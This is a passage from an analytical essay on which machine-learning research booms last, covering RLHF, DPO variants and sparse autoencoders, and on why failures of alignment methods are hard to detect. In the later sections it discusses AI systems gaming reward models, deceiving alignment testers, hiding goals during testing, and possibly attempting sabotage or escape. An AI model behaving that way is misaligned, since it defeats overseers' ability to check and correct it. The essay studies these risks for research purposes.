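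The table gives each predictor's forecast for the four booms. The last two columns count correct forecasts under two definitions of lasting. Under the strict definition, a method must still do the job it was invented for, and only contrastive learning passes. Under the loose definition, people need only still use part of the work, so architecture search and GANs also pass. People now use architecture search to shrink language models, as in Puzzle, and GAN discriminators to help train fast image generators.

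| Predictor | Capsules | Architecture search | GANs | Contrastive learning | Correct, strict | Correct, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales with computation | fade | last | last | last | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Fits existing hardware | fade | last | last | last | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Simple recipe | fade | fade | fade | last | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Gain survives a tuned baseline | fade | fade | last | last | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
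| Famous proposer or laboratory | last | last | last | last | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Several of these entries are debatable. The GAN loss fits on one line, but GANs need so much tuning that "simple" seems wrong. The baseline column for GANs refers to older kinds of image generator, and it seems unlikely that tuning would have made them competitive. For the hundreds of GAN variants, though, comparison with a tuned baseline would have correctly predicted that most would fade.

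Fame is the weakest predictor of which booms last, because famous researchers or labs were behind all of them. Google Brain started the boom in architecture search, GANs came from Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, and contrastive predictive coding came from DeepMind. Hinton proposed capsules, which faded, and co-authored SimCLR, which lasted. Fame probably helps explain how large a boom gets.

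Scalability and hardware fit predict the same outcome in each of these four cases, so the cases cannot show which is the better predictor. The two are also linked in practice, because researchers can only scale up a method that runs well on the machines they have.

The perfect scores are weak evidence. Random guessing would get all four cases right one time in 16, and if all five predictors were independent random guesses, at least one would have a perfect score 28% of the time. Choosing between two definitions of success raises the odds further. The tuned baseline deserves the most attention because it does reasonably well under both definitions and is the only predictor that researchers measured directly in most of these cases.

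### "It scaled" as a verdict after the fact

Using scalability to predict which booms last is partly circular. People say a method scaled once somebody has built a large version that works, and somebody builds one only if enough people believe in the method to pay for it. A method that nobody tried to scale then looks like one that could not scale. Anyone filling in the table above also already knows how each boom turned out.

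The one attempt at a systematic test has the same weakness. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) took 200 random papers from almost every year of CVPR, a large computer vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. They had three language models rate each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five qualities drawn from Sutton's essay, then compared the ratings with citation counts. Together, the five ratings explained 31% of the variation in log citations among papers from 2017, and between 9% and 18% for each year from 2018 on.

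Among the 2017 papers, one extra point for scalability was associated with about 2.1 times as many citations, holding the other ratings fixed. One extra point for preferring search to human rules of thumb was associated with about 30% fewer, and that relationship was negative in every year from 2016 to 2021, when architecture search was at its height. The ratings overlap a good deal, so their separate effects are uncertain, but the results are consistent with learning having been a better bet than search.

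The raters, though, were models from 2024. They had learned from text written after it was clear which ideas had succeeded, so they may have rated an abstract as scalable because its approach later did well. Citations are also only a proxy for lasting use, since a method can collect them for years during a boom and then be abandoned. To avoid hindsight, researchers would have to forecast a method's success while it is new, from something they can measure at that time.

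### Measuring the slope in the first year

Hooker describes scalability as how much performance improves with more resources. Researchers can estimate this slope early by training the old and new methods at three sizes and tuning both equally at each size.

Suppose that the old method's loss falls as a·C^(−p) and the new one's as b·C^(−q), where C is the computation used for training and both losses count only the part above the lowest achievable value. Now ask how many times less computation the new method needs to match the old one. This number, the compute-equivalent gain, grows in proportion to

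C^(1 − p/q)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every size. With made-up values of 0.07 for p and 0.09 for q, the gain grows by a factor of 1.7 for every tenfold increase in computation, and by a factor of about 21 over a millionfold increase. Over a hundredfold range, which a university might afford, the ratio between the two losses would change by about 10%. That is small but well above the usual differences between random seeds in language modelling, provided both methods are equally well tuned.

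By 2017, researchers had a way to measure how architectures scale. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a team at Baidu used about 50 GPU-years to train networks on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, images and speech. In each domain, the loss fell along a smooth curve as the data grew. For word-level language models, doubling the data cut the loss by about 4.4% for both the LSTM and the Recurrent Highway Network. The team concluded that better architectures lower the curve without making it steeper, so researchers could compare architectures on small datasets.

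The recurrent networks in that comparison were close relatives, though a reader in early 2018 could reasonably have concluded from it that there was no point in measuring slopes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the LSTM with the transformer, using models of about 1.6 to 29 million weights and measuring against computation instead of data. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so their slopes differed. Removing several later improvements from the transformer hardly changed its slope. Most of the individual improvements tested were worth less than a factor of two.

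Models that small were affordable in 2018, so a slope test would probably have picked out the transformer in its first year. The size of the gap between transformers and LSTMs is less certain. The LSTM is another neglected baseline: Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling it, and they acknowledge that more tuning at every size might narrow the gap.

The same test would have had mixed success on the four booms:

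- **Capsules:** MNIST would have shown nothing, because the error was already too low to leave much room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, deeper capsule networks would have done worse, and the test would have correctly advised against them.
- **Architecture search:** here the useful slope is accuracy against search effort. In the DARTS space, the best of 100 random networks should beat the best of 8 by only about a quarter of a point, for 12 times the computation. Researchers could have estimated this poor return by training a few dozen random networks.
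- **GANs:** BigGAN would have passed. No test of GANs could have foreseen diffusion models, which became competitive only years later. Recording how many runs collapsed at each size would have given some warning of the weakness that diffusion models later exploited.
- **Contrastive learning:** in 2018 there was little beyond contrastive predictive coding to test. Two years later, SimCLR's large gain from a wider network would have been a clear pass.

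### What three sizes can miss

Comparing how well architectures scale requires training them at sizes that are far enough apart. Across all the sizes they trained, Tay and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.54 for the plain transformer and 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer, where higher means more improvement from added computation. Fitting a line through only the three smallest sizes gives both models the same slope, with the loss falling by about 0.74 for each tenfold increase in computation, so a group that trained only those sizes would have missed the difference.

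Judging by slope alone can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. A transformer with gated linear units had a slope of 0.49, lower than the plain transformer's, but it had a lower loss at every size except the largest, where the two tied. SwiGLU, a closely related design, is now part of the standard transformer. The Switch Transformer, which uses a mixture of experts, had a slope of just 0.23, yet mixtures of experts are common in today's large models. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled their largest Switch model badly, so its slope partly reflects their settings. Reporting the compute-equivalent gain at each size alongside the slope would reveal the advantage of gated linear units, but it wouldn't correct for a badly scaled model.

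Other work has tried to make such forecasts more practical. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) compared larger models, longer training and combinations of several models as ways to use four times as much computation. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes how to use small runs to predict a large model's test performance and choose its configuration.

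Even a well-run test is limited by the hardware of its day. Convolutional networks existed in the 1980s, but a slope measured on that decade's processors would have covered only networks far smaller than the ones that later excelled. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method could do worse than the baseline at small sizes and better at large ones. A first-year test on small models would reject such a method, and only a group with far more computing power could discover the mistake.

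## Two booms in alignment methods: human feedback and sparse autoencoders

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or to check whether it does. Research on these methods has had booms too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers people prefer, and it became a standard step in building chatbots. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list the concepts a language model uses internally. They dominated research on the inner workings of such models in 2024, then lost many supporters in 2025.

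### Training on people's choices

It is hard to write down what makes an answer good, but people can usually pick the better of two answers. RLHF uses such choices as a training signal. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, describe three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: the model trains on example questions with good answers.
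2. Reward modelling: people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. Reward maximisation: reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

If r(y) is the score of answer y, y_w the answer people preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the reward model minimises

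−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

where σ turns a number into a probability. With scores of 2 and 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and the loss is 0.31. The relativistic GAN loss has the same form, with a real and a fake image in place of the two answers.

The third stage maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If it slightly favours long answers, a model trained hard against it will learn to ramble. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised as recently as September 2026, names this length bias as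 one of the method's known problems.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train game-playing programs and simulated robots, by having people choose between pairs of short video clips. From 2019 to 2022 researchers applied the method to language models, for tasks such as summarising text and following instructions. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it famous.

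Lambert illustrates the effect of this later training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no such training, named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated facts, including a deadline in a gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other fine-tuning, answered in two sentences.

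After ChatGPT, many papers proposed that a limited amount of supervised fine-tuning could replace RLHF. According to Lambert, later work showed repeatedly that it could not. This time the simpler baseline was not an adequate substitute, though it remains much cheaper.

### Direct preference optimization and its variants

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the objective in the third stage has an exact solution:

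π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss,

−log σ(β·d), with d = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

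For example, suppose a question has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and π_ref gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.5, the best model gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Then d = log(0.88/0.12) = 2 and β·d = 1, which is the difference between the two rewards. The language model therefore also serves as a reward model, and ordinary gradient descent on a fixed list of comparisons can train it.

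Since the loss fits on one line, anyone with a few GPUs could change it and test the result. The table shows some of the variants.

| Method | Loss | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β·d) | |
| IPO | (d − 1/(2β))² | aims for a fixed gap |
| SimPO | −log σ(β·s − γ), where s is the gap in log probability per token | drops the reference model, adds a margin γ |
| ORPO | −log π(y_w) − λ log σ(o), where o is the gap in log odds | merges alignment with supervised fine-tuning |
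| APO-Zero | −σ(β·r_w) + σ(β·r_l), where r_w and r_l are the two terms of d | scores each answer separately |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO tends to overfit when one answer always wins, which IPO addresses. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.47 at a gap of 5 and 0.007 at a gap of 50, so training can always lower it by widening the gap. The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 5. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length because each token lowers the answer's probability, so a long answer has a lower probability than a short one of the same quality. KTO, another variant, learns from single answers that people marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

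By early 2025, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar complained in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* that the "vast number" of DPO variants made the field hard to navigate. They derived SimPO and several others from a single framework. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is devoted to the variants.

The variants also brought new hyperparameters. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that tuning them often takes substantial compute. α-DPO aims to make results less sensitive to β and γ by blending DPO with SimPO, but this adds another hyperparameter, α.

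### What happened when all the variants got the same tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO with seven variants. They mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B on public preference data and had other language models judge its answers to general instructions. They repeated the comparison with a smaller Llama model, Mistral 7B and, for mathematics, two Qwen models. In the main experiments, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates to find each method's best result.

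ORPO and a related method, ASFT, were introduced as one-stage methods without β. For a fair comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues added a separate supervised stage and a β to each, and both methods worked better. This weakens the case for ORPO, whose selling point was that it needed only one stage.

After tuning, every method scored about the same as DPO or worse, and many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared. The 2017 comparison of GAN losses had a very similar result.

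The choice between pairwise and pointwise losses did matter. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so their losses depend on the gap between the two answers. APO-Zero and ASFT are pointwise, so they push the preferred answer up and the rejected one down separately. The pointwise methods tended to do worse, which Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute to biases in the data that differ from question to question. For example, if a question is so easy that both answers are good, a pairwise loss falls when the better answer moves ahead, even if the model makes both more likely. A pointwise loss also penalises the model for making the other good answer more likely.

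The study used fixed lists of comparisons, so it does not settle whether DPO is as good as full RLHF, in which the reward model scores fresh answers from the current model. Its judges were language models standing in for the people whose preferences the methods are supposed to capture. But every method had the same judges, so the finding that the variants are nearly interchangeable seems fairly safe.

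### What training uses in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which Lambert divides into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning, which covers RLHF and methods such as DPO, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest, uses tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a maths problem with a known solution. Lambert's textbook also covers on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's assessment of the student's own answers.

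RLHF dominates the preference stage, and Lambert calls it crucial where performance matters most. The basic idea from 2017, learning a reward from comparisons, is still in use. Most changes to the DPO loss seem to have added little, though researchers were still publishing new ones in 2026.

### Superposition and the hope of reading a model's concepts

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, finding out what a model represents internally. At each layer, a language model computes a few thousand numbers for every token, called activations. Reading them one at a time is not very informative, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

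One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. If only A is active, measuring the activations along the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If A and B are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts are detected but at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

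A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(xW_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the model's activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and z is a much longer list of numbers called latents. The function f sets most latents to zero. Each row of W_dec is a direction that the autoencoder has learned and that researchers hope corresponds to a concept. Training minimises

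|x − x̂|² + λ·|z|₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which |z|₀ counts the latents that are not zero. Using one more latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. In the example with three concepts, the directions A, B and C describe any single active concept with one latent, whereas the two neurons would need two numbers for B or C, so the penalty favours the real concepts. (Gradient descent cannot work directly on a count, so early versions penalised the sum of the latents' sizes instead.)

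Sparse autoencoders appealed to researchers because they didn't have to know in advance what to look for. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can find only the concept in its labelled examples. An autoencoder might also find concepts nobody had thought of, including ones related to deception. Researchers who wanted to use autoencoders for safety hoped to get a complete list of what a model represents.

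### The boom of 2023 and 2024

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023) and an Anthropic paper published a few weeks later started the boom in sparse autoencoders. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified the latent for the bridge. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a large public set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

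New sparse autoencoder designs came quickly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight architectures from October 2023 to December 2024, five of them from May to July 2024. They differ mainly in how they make the latents sparse. For example, TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.

Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoder designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They also used language models to describe each latent from the texts that activate it, and scored how well the descriptions predicted further activations. Both scores are proxies, because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to check against. Few papers had tested whether autoencoders did useful tasks better than simpler tools.

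### AxBench and steering

Golden Gate Claude was an example of steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with other steering methods in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, so the autoencoders had a latent for every concept.

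For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any one gives zero. For detection, each method had to identify which texts contained the concept. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

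| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest methods. It finds a concept's direction by averaging the activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. It needs labelled examples, but a language model wrote the 144 examples per concept for less than a cent.

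Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain part of the result. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoder often had a suitable latent whose description was poor. But counting words scores about as well, and choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen claimed in the title of a 2026 reply that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents to tags by how reliably each latent was active on posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, the autoencoder scored about as well as AxBench's fine-tuning baseline. That is far above the score for difference in means in AxBench, though AxBench tested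 different concepts. Prompting still scored higher than the autoencoder.

The reply shows that some latents steer well. But AxBench tested steering towards given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen picked concepts for which a good latent existed. Prompting also scored higher with their labels, so the concepts were probably easier. They suggest that choosing a strength for each latent helped, because they say AxBench used one strength for all latents. Wu and colleagues, however, report choosing it separately for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, the results were about as poor as AxBench's. They call steering "controlled damage" to the model and see it as useful for research rather than for products.

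### Sparse probing against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline had run on the front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with probes that could use only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

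Autoencoder probes ought to help in most of the settings tested: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. In most of them, the researchers picked whichever of several methods did best on validation data, and measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the test score. This procedure guards against picking the luckiest of many autoencoders. On average, the test score did not improve in any of the settings, and with plenty of data it got slightly worse.

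One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words rather than their meaning.

Anthropic had earlier reported that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. Its probes took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the baseline a comparable improvement, by letting an ordinary probe learn which tokens to weigh most, the share fell to 8.7%. The original gain had come largely from a weak baseline, as in metric learning and the robustness test of capsule networks.

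The eight architectures did little to change this. Newer ones scored slightly better in probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. This is the clearest parallel to the GAN losses, since most of the variants improved a score without making the tool more useful.

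One autoencoder latent for ungrammatical text did not match some of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Ordinary probes could find the same errors once the team knew to look for them, but the latent was more accurate than the probes on the mislabelled sentences.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results, in a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team had little reason to want the method to fail, since it had built Gemma Scope and one of its leaders, Neel Nanda, had done much to popularise autoencoders. Nanda was also the senior author of the probing paper.

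The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

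- Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt.
- A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training data.
- Probes using about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training, but clearly worse on the new kinds.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Ordinary probes also did worse when they received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some information about harmful intent.

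Smith and colleagues decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority. They said that this result alone would not have justified the decision, but that other groups had found similar failures and the successes mostly came from niche tasks. They also speculated that the field had over-invested. They still found autoencoders useful for debugging, since latents had helped them see that formatting details, such as a closing bracket, indicated the class of many prompts.

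Sam Marks, whose earlier work had used latents to trace how a model reaches its outputs, objected that such probing does not test the main claims for autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a linear probe is already the right tool for someone with a clean labelled dataset. The DeepMind researchers replied that they would have accepted a slightly worse score, but took the large gap to mean that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

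Marks seems right that probing is not the best use of autoencoders. He sees more promise in cases where labelled data for a concept is unavailable. In one experiment, his team used autoencoder latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions, without using gender labels. Later work found that deleting gendered words also did well on this task. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive but maintains that the general argument holds.

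### Autoencoders on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned concepts should find few in it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well each description predicted which tokens activated its latent.

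Random and trained networks had similar scores in the larger models, but trained networks scored higher in the smallest ones. Scores fell to about chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random code.

Random networks score so well because they still process the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent that responds to one particular word, and such a latent is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each latent. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. This didn't happen in the random networks. So the usual score missed something that the autoencoders had found in the trained networks.

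The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, takes this as evidence that automatic descriptions are still bad, not that autoencoders are. That is reasonable, but it still leaves the earlier evidence weak, because many papers had relied on those descriptions to show that their latents were meaningful.

Two other tests give reason to doubt that the latents are a model's true concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same across seeds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, used artificial data with known concepts. Three of four leading architectures explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only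 7–9% of the concepts, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong set of directions.

### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues argued that trying to completely reverse engineer large models had not produced useful results soon enough, and that researchers should choose projects that would be useful in the near term. Anthropic has turned to related tools such as transcoders, which learn a sparse approximation of a computation inside the model instead of a sparse description of its state at one point.

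In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one participant compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which sort unlabeled data into groups that can suggest ideas but may not match real categories. Marks largely agreed and said he had always used autoencoders that way. On this more modest view, autoencoders disappointed only people who expected a complete and exact list of a model's concepts, but that hope had also justified much of the investment.

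Agarriga thinks the reaction against sparse autoencoders has gone too far, although they didn't help with Agarriga's research on small networks. The blog post argues that they are the best attempt so far to break a model's activations down into concepts, and that many latents make sense. It also describes how researchers can work around poor reconstruction when tracing a model's computation, by keeping the reconstruction error as a separate component. If that component plays an important part in a result, they know that the latents don't explain it.

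Its proposals include rewarding useful latents through reinforcement learning and replacing the assumption that each concept is a straight direction. The first would produce another autoencoder variant, and eight variants have already shown no significant gain in probing. The second is more interesting because, if concepts are not straight directions, training the same kind of autoencoder better would not find them.

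## How each field finds out that a method has failed

Researchers found the weaknesses of the DPO variants and of sparse autoencoders in much the same way as those of the GAN losses: somebody ran the new method against a simple baseline and tuned both. Some fields make that easy and others make it nearly impossible. Five questions account for most of the difference:

- Is there a shared score, so that different groups can compare results?
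- How close is the score to the real goal?
- What does a decisive test cost?
- Do people outside the field use the method, and abandon it when it fails?
- Does the tested system react to being tested?

The table gives the answers for each boom. The last column counts calendar years from the start of the boom to the first large fair comparison. The bottom row covers a problem rather than a boom, that of finding out whether a capable model has a goal it does not show. Many alignment methods exist to solve this problem.

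| Case | Shared score | Close to the real goal? | Decisive test | Outside users who leave | Reacts to testing | Years to a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | CIFAR-10 accuracy | loosely | tens of thousands of dollars | few at first | no | 3 (2016–2019) |
| Capsule networks | accuracy on small images | loosely | a few small networks per method | almost none | no | 2 (2017–2019) |
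| GANs | FID, from 2017 | partly | 6.85 GPU-years | yes, for diffusion models | no | 3 (2014–2017) |
| Contrastive learning | linear evaluation on ImageNet | fairly | dozens of ImageNet runs | yes | no | 4 (2018–2022) |
| Metric learning | nearest-match accuracy | closely | 50 tuning rounds and ten reruns per loss | some | no | 14 (2006–2020) |
| Pruning | none in common | unclear | 800 networks | some | no | about 5 (2015–2020) |
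| Neural recommenders | ranking scores, on many datasets | partly | 35 trials per baseline | some | no | about 4 (2015–2019) |
| Changes to the transformer | loss and language tests | fairly | over 40 large training runs | yes | no | 4 (2017–2021) |
| Optimizers | none before the public contests | closely, in the contests | 53,760 small runs | yes | no | 6 (2014–2020) |
| DPO variants | ratings by other language models | partly | at least 24 training runs per method | yes | probably not | 2 (2023–2025) |
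| Sparse autoencoders | reconstruction error | loosely | cheap, once somebody has trained the autoencoders | few | no | 2 (2023–2025) |
| Hidden goals in capable models | none | unclear | nobody has one | no, since users may not notice | yes | none yet |

Some of the start dates are a matter of judgement. The 14 years for metric learning are counted from the 2006 loss, but the badly implemented baseline that later papers copied dates from 2016, and counting from then, the correction took four years. People were also pruning networks and inventing optimizers long before the dates in the table.

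The median wait is four years for the nine ordinary machine learning cases and two years for the two alignment cases. This counts somewhat in alignment's favour, but a boom has a number in the last column only if somebody eventually tested the method, so the table leaves out alignment methods that nobody has compared with anything.

The amount of compute a test needs explains little about how long it takes to appear. Metric learning was among the fields that needed the least compute to check, but its check took the longest to appear, while the GAN study used almost seven GPU-years and came out within three years. Nobody in metric learning seems to have had a reason to doubt the published numbers.

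The bottom row differs from the rest on the fifth question. In ordinary machine learning, researchers react to the test, by tuning on the test set or by submitting 27 variants to a leaderboard and publishing the best, but the network being tested does not.

### Why alignment may be worse placed

When a GAN fails, researchers can see it right away, because it makes bad versions of the pictures they want. Much alignment research is about how systems that do not exist yet will behave, and those systems may be better than their developers at the tasks the developers would need to check. Tests on current models are evidence about later systems only if the results carry over, and nobody can measure how well they carry over until the later systems exist.

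The usual training signal is also a poor substitute for the goal. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, including those whose mistakes they miss. As long as raters can spot most errors, approval and alignment roughly agree. When the work is harder to judge, approval becomes a worse measure of alignment, and researchers can't see this in the ratings because a convincing wrong answer gets the same high score as a right one.

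The alignment researcher Leo Gao explains the difficulty in terms of verification. Some people at AI companies expect that an AI as able as the best human researchers will arrive soon, resemble today's models, and build its own successor, which will build the next, and so on up to superintelligence. In Gao's account, this goes well if the first system is aligned and each system can align the one after it. Gao considers the first condition more or less within reach, since current models mostly try to do what people ask. The danger is that at some point a model will be able to build its successor but not align it.

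Gao expects this because progress on capabilities is easier to verify than progress on alignment. To check that a system is superintelligent, one can ask it to make a trillion dollars. Even if it cheats, for example by hacking the bank, it has shown enormous ability. A test of alignment has to distinguish an aligned system from one that is tricking the tester, which gets harder as the system gets smarter.

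Even small failure rates matter in a chain like this. If each step had, say, a 95% chance of success, ten steps in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Without a way to check individual steps, nobody can tell whether the true chance per step is 95% or 50%.

Gao notes that capabilities are not perfectly measurable either, since developers routinely train towards benchmarks until the scores lose their meaning, so the contrast is clearest for very capable systems. There may also be some property that implies alignment and is much easier to check, and developers could then make up for the extra difficulty by using more computing power on it. Gao thinks such a property is plausible but offers no example, and does not consider the whole scenario likely. If it were true, Gao argues, work on current models would be more valuable, because the first system in the chain would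 be much like the ones researchers can already experiment on.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that the current level of alignment would be enough, arguing that if many more capable copies of today's agents did alignment research, at least a couple would probably attempt subtle sabotage or escape. Neither side had an experiment that could settle this, which rather supports Gao's main point.

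### Wentworth on easy problems, and the replies

Alignment theorist John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field mostly works on problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The essay's main explanation is selection, which it illustrates with two hypothetical researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and keeps getting funded. It is very hard to measure how much Bob's work helps humanity survive, but anyone can see that he is producing something.

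Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which is that a newcomer who notices the hard part of a problem and sees no way to start will turn to something easier within seconds and justify it afterwards. A third pressure comes from companies, where a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI will tend to adopt whichever safety theory is compatible with racing. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

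The selection argument is plausible, but it doesn't fully support the essay's conclusion. Wentworth concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on, and assumes that they are not. Ordinary machine learning faces the same pressure. Architecture search researchers kept using CIFAR-10 for years, but engineers who needed a fast network for a phone eventually redirected some of the work towards a useful goal. Alignment has fewer outside users who could redirect its research in this way.

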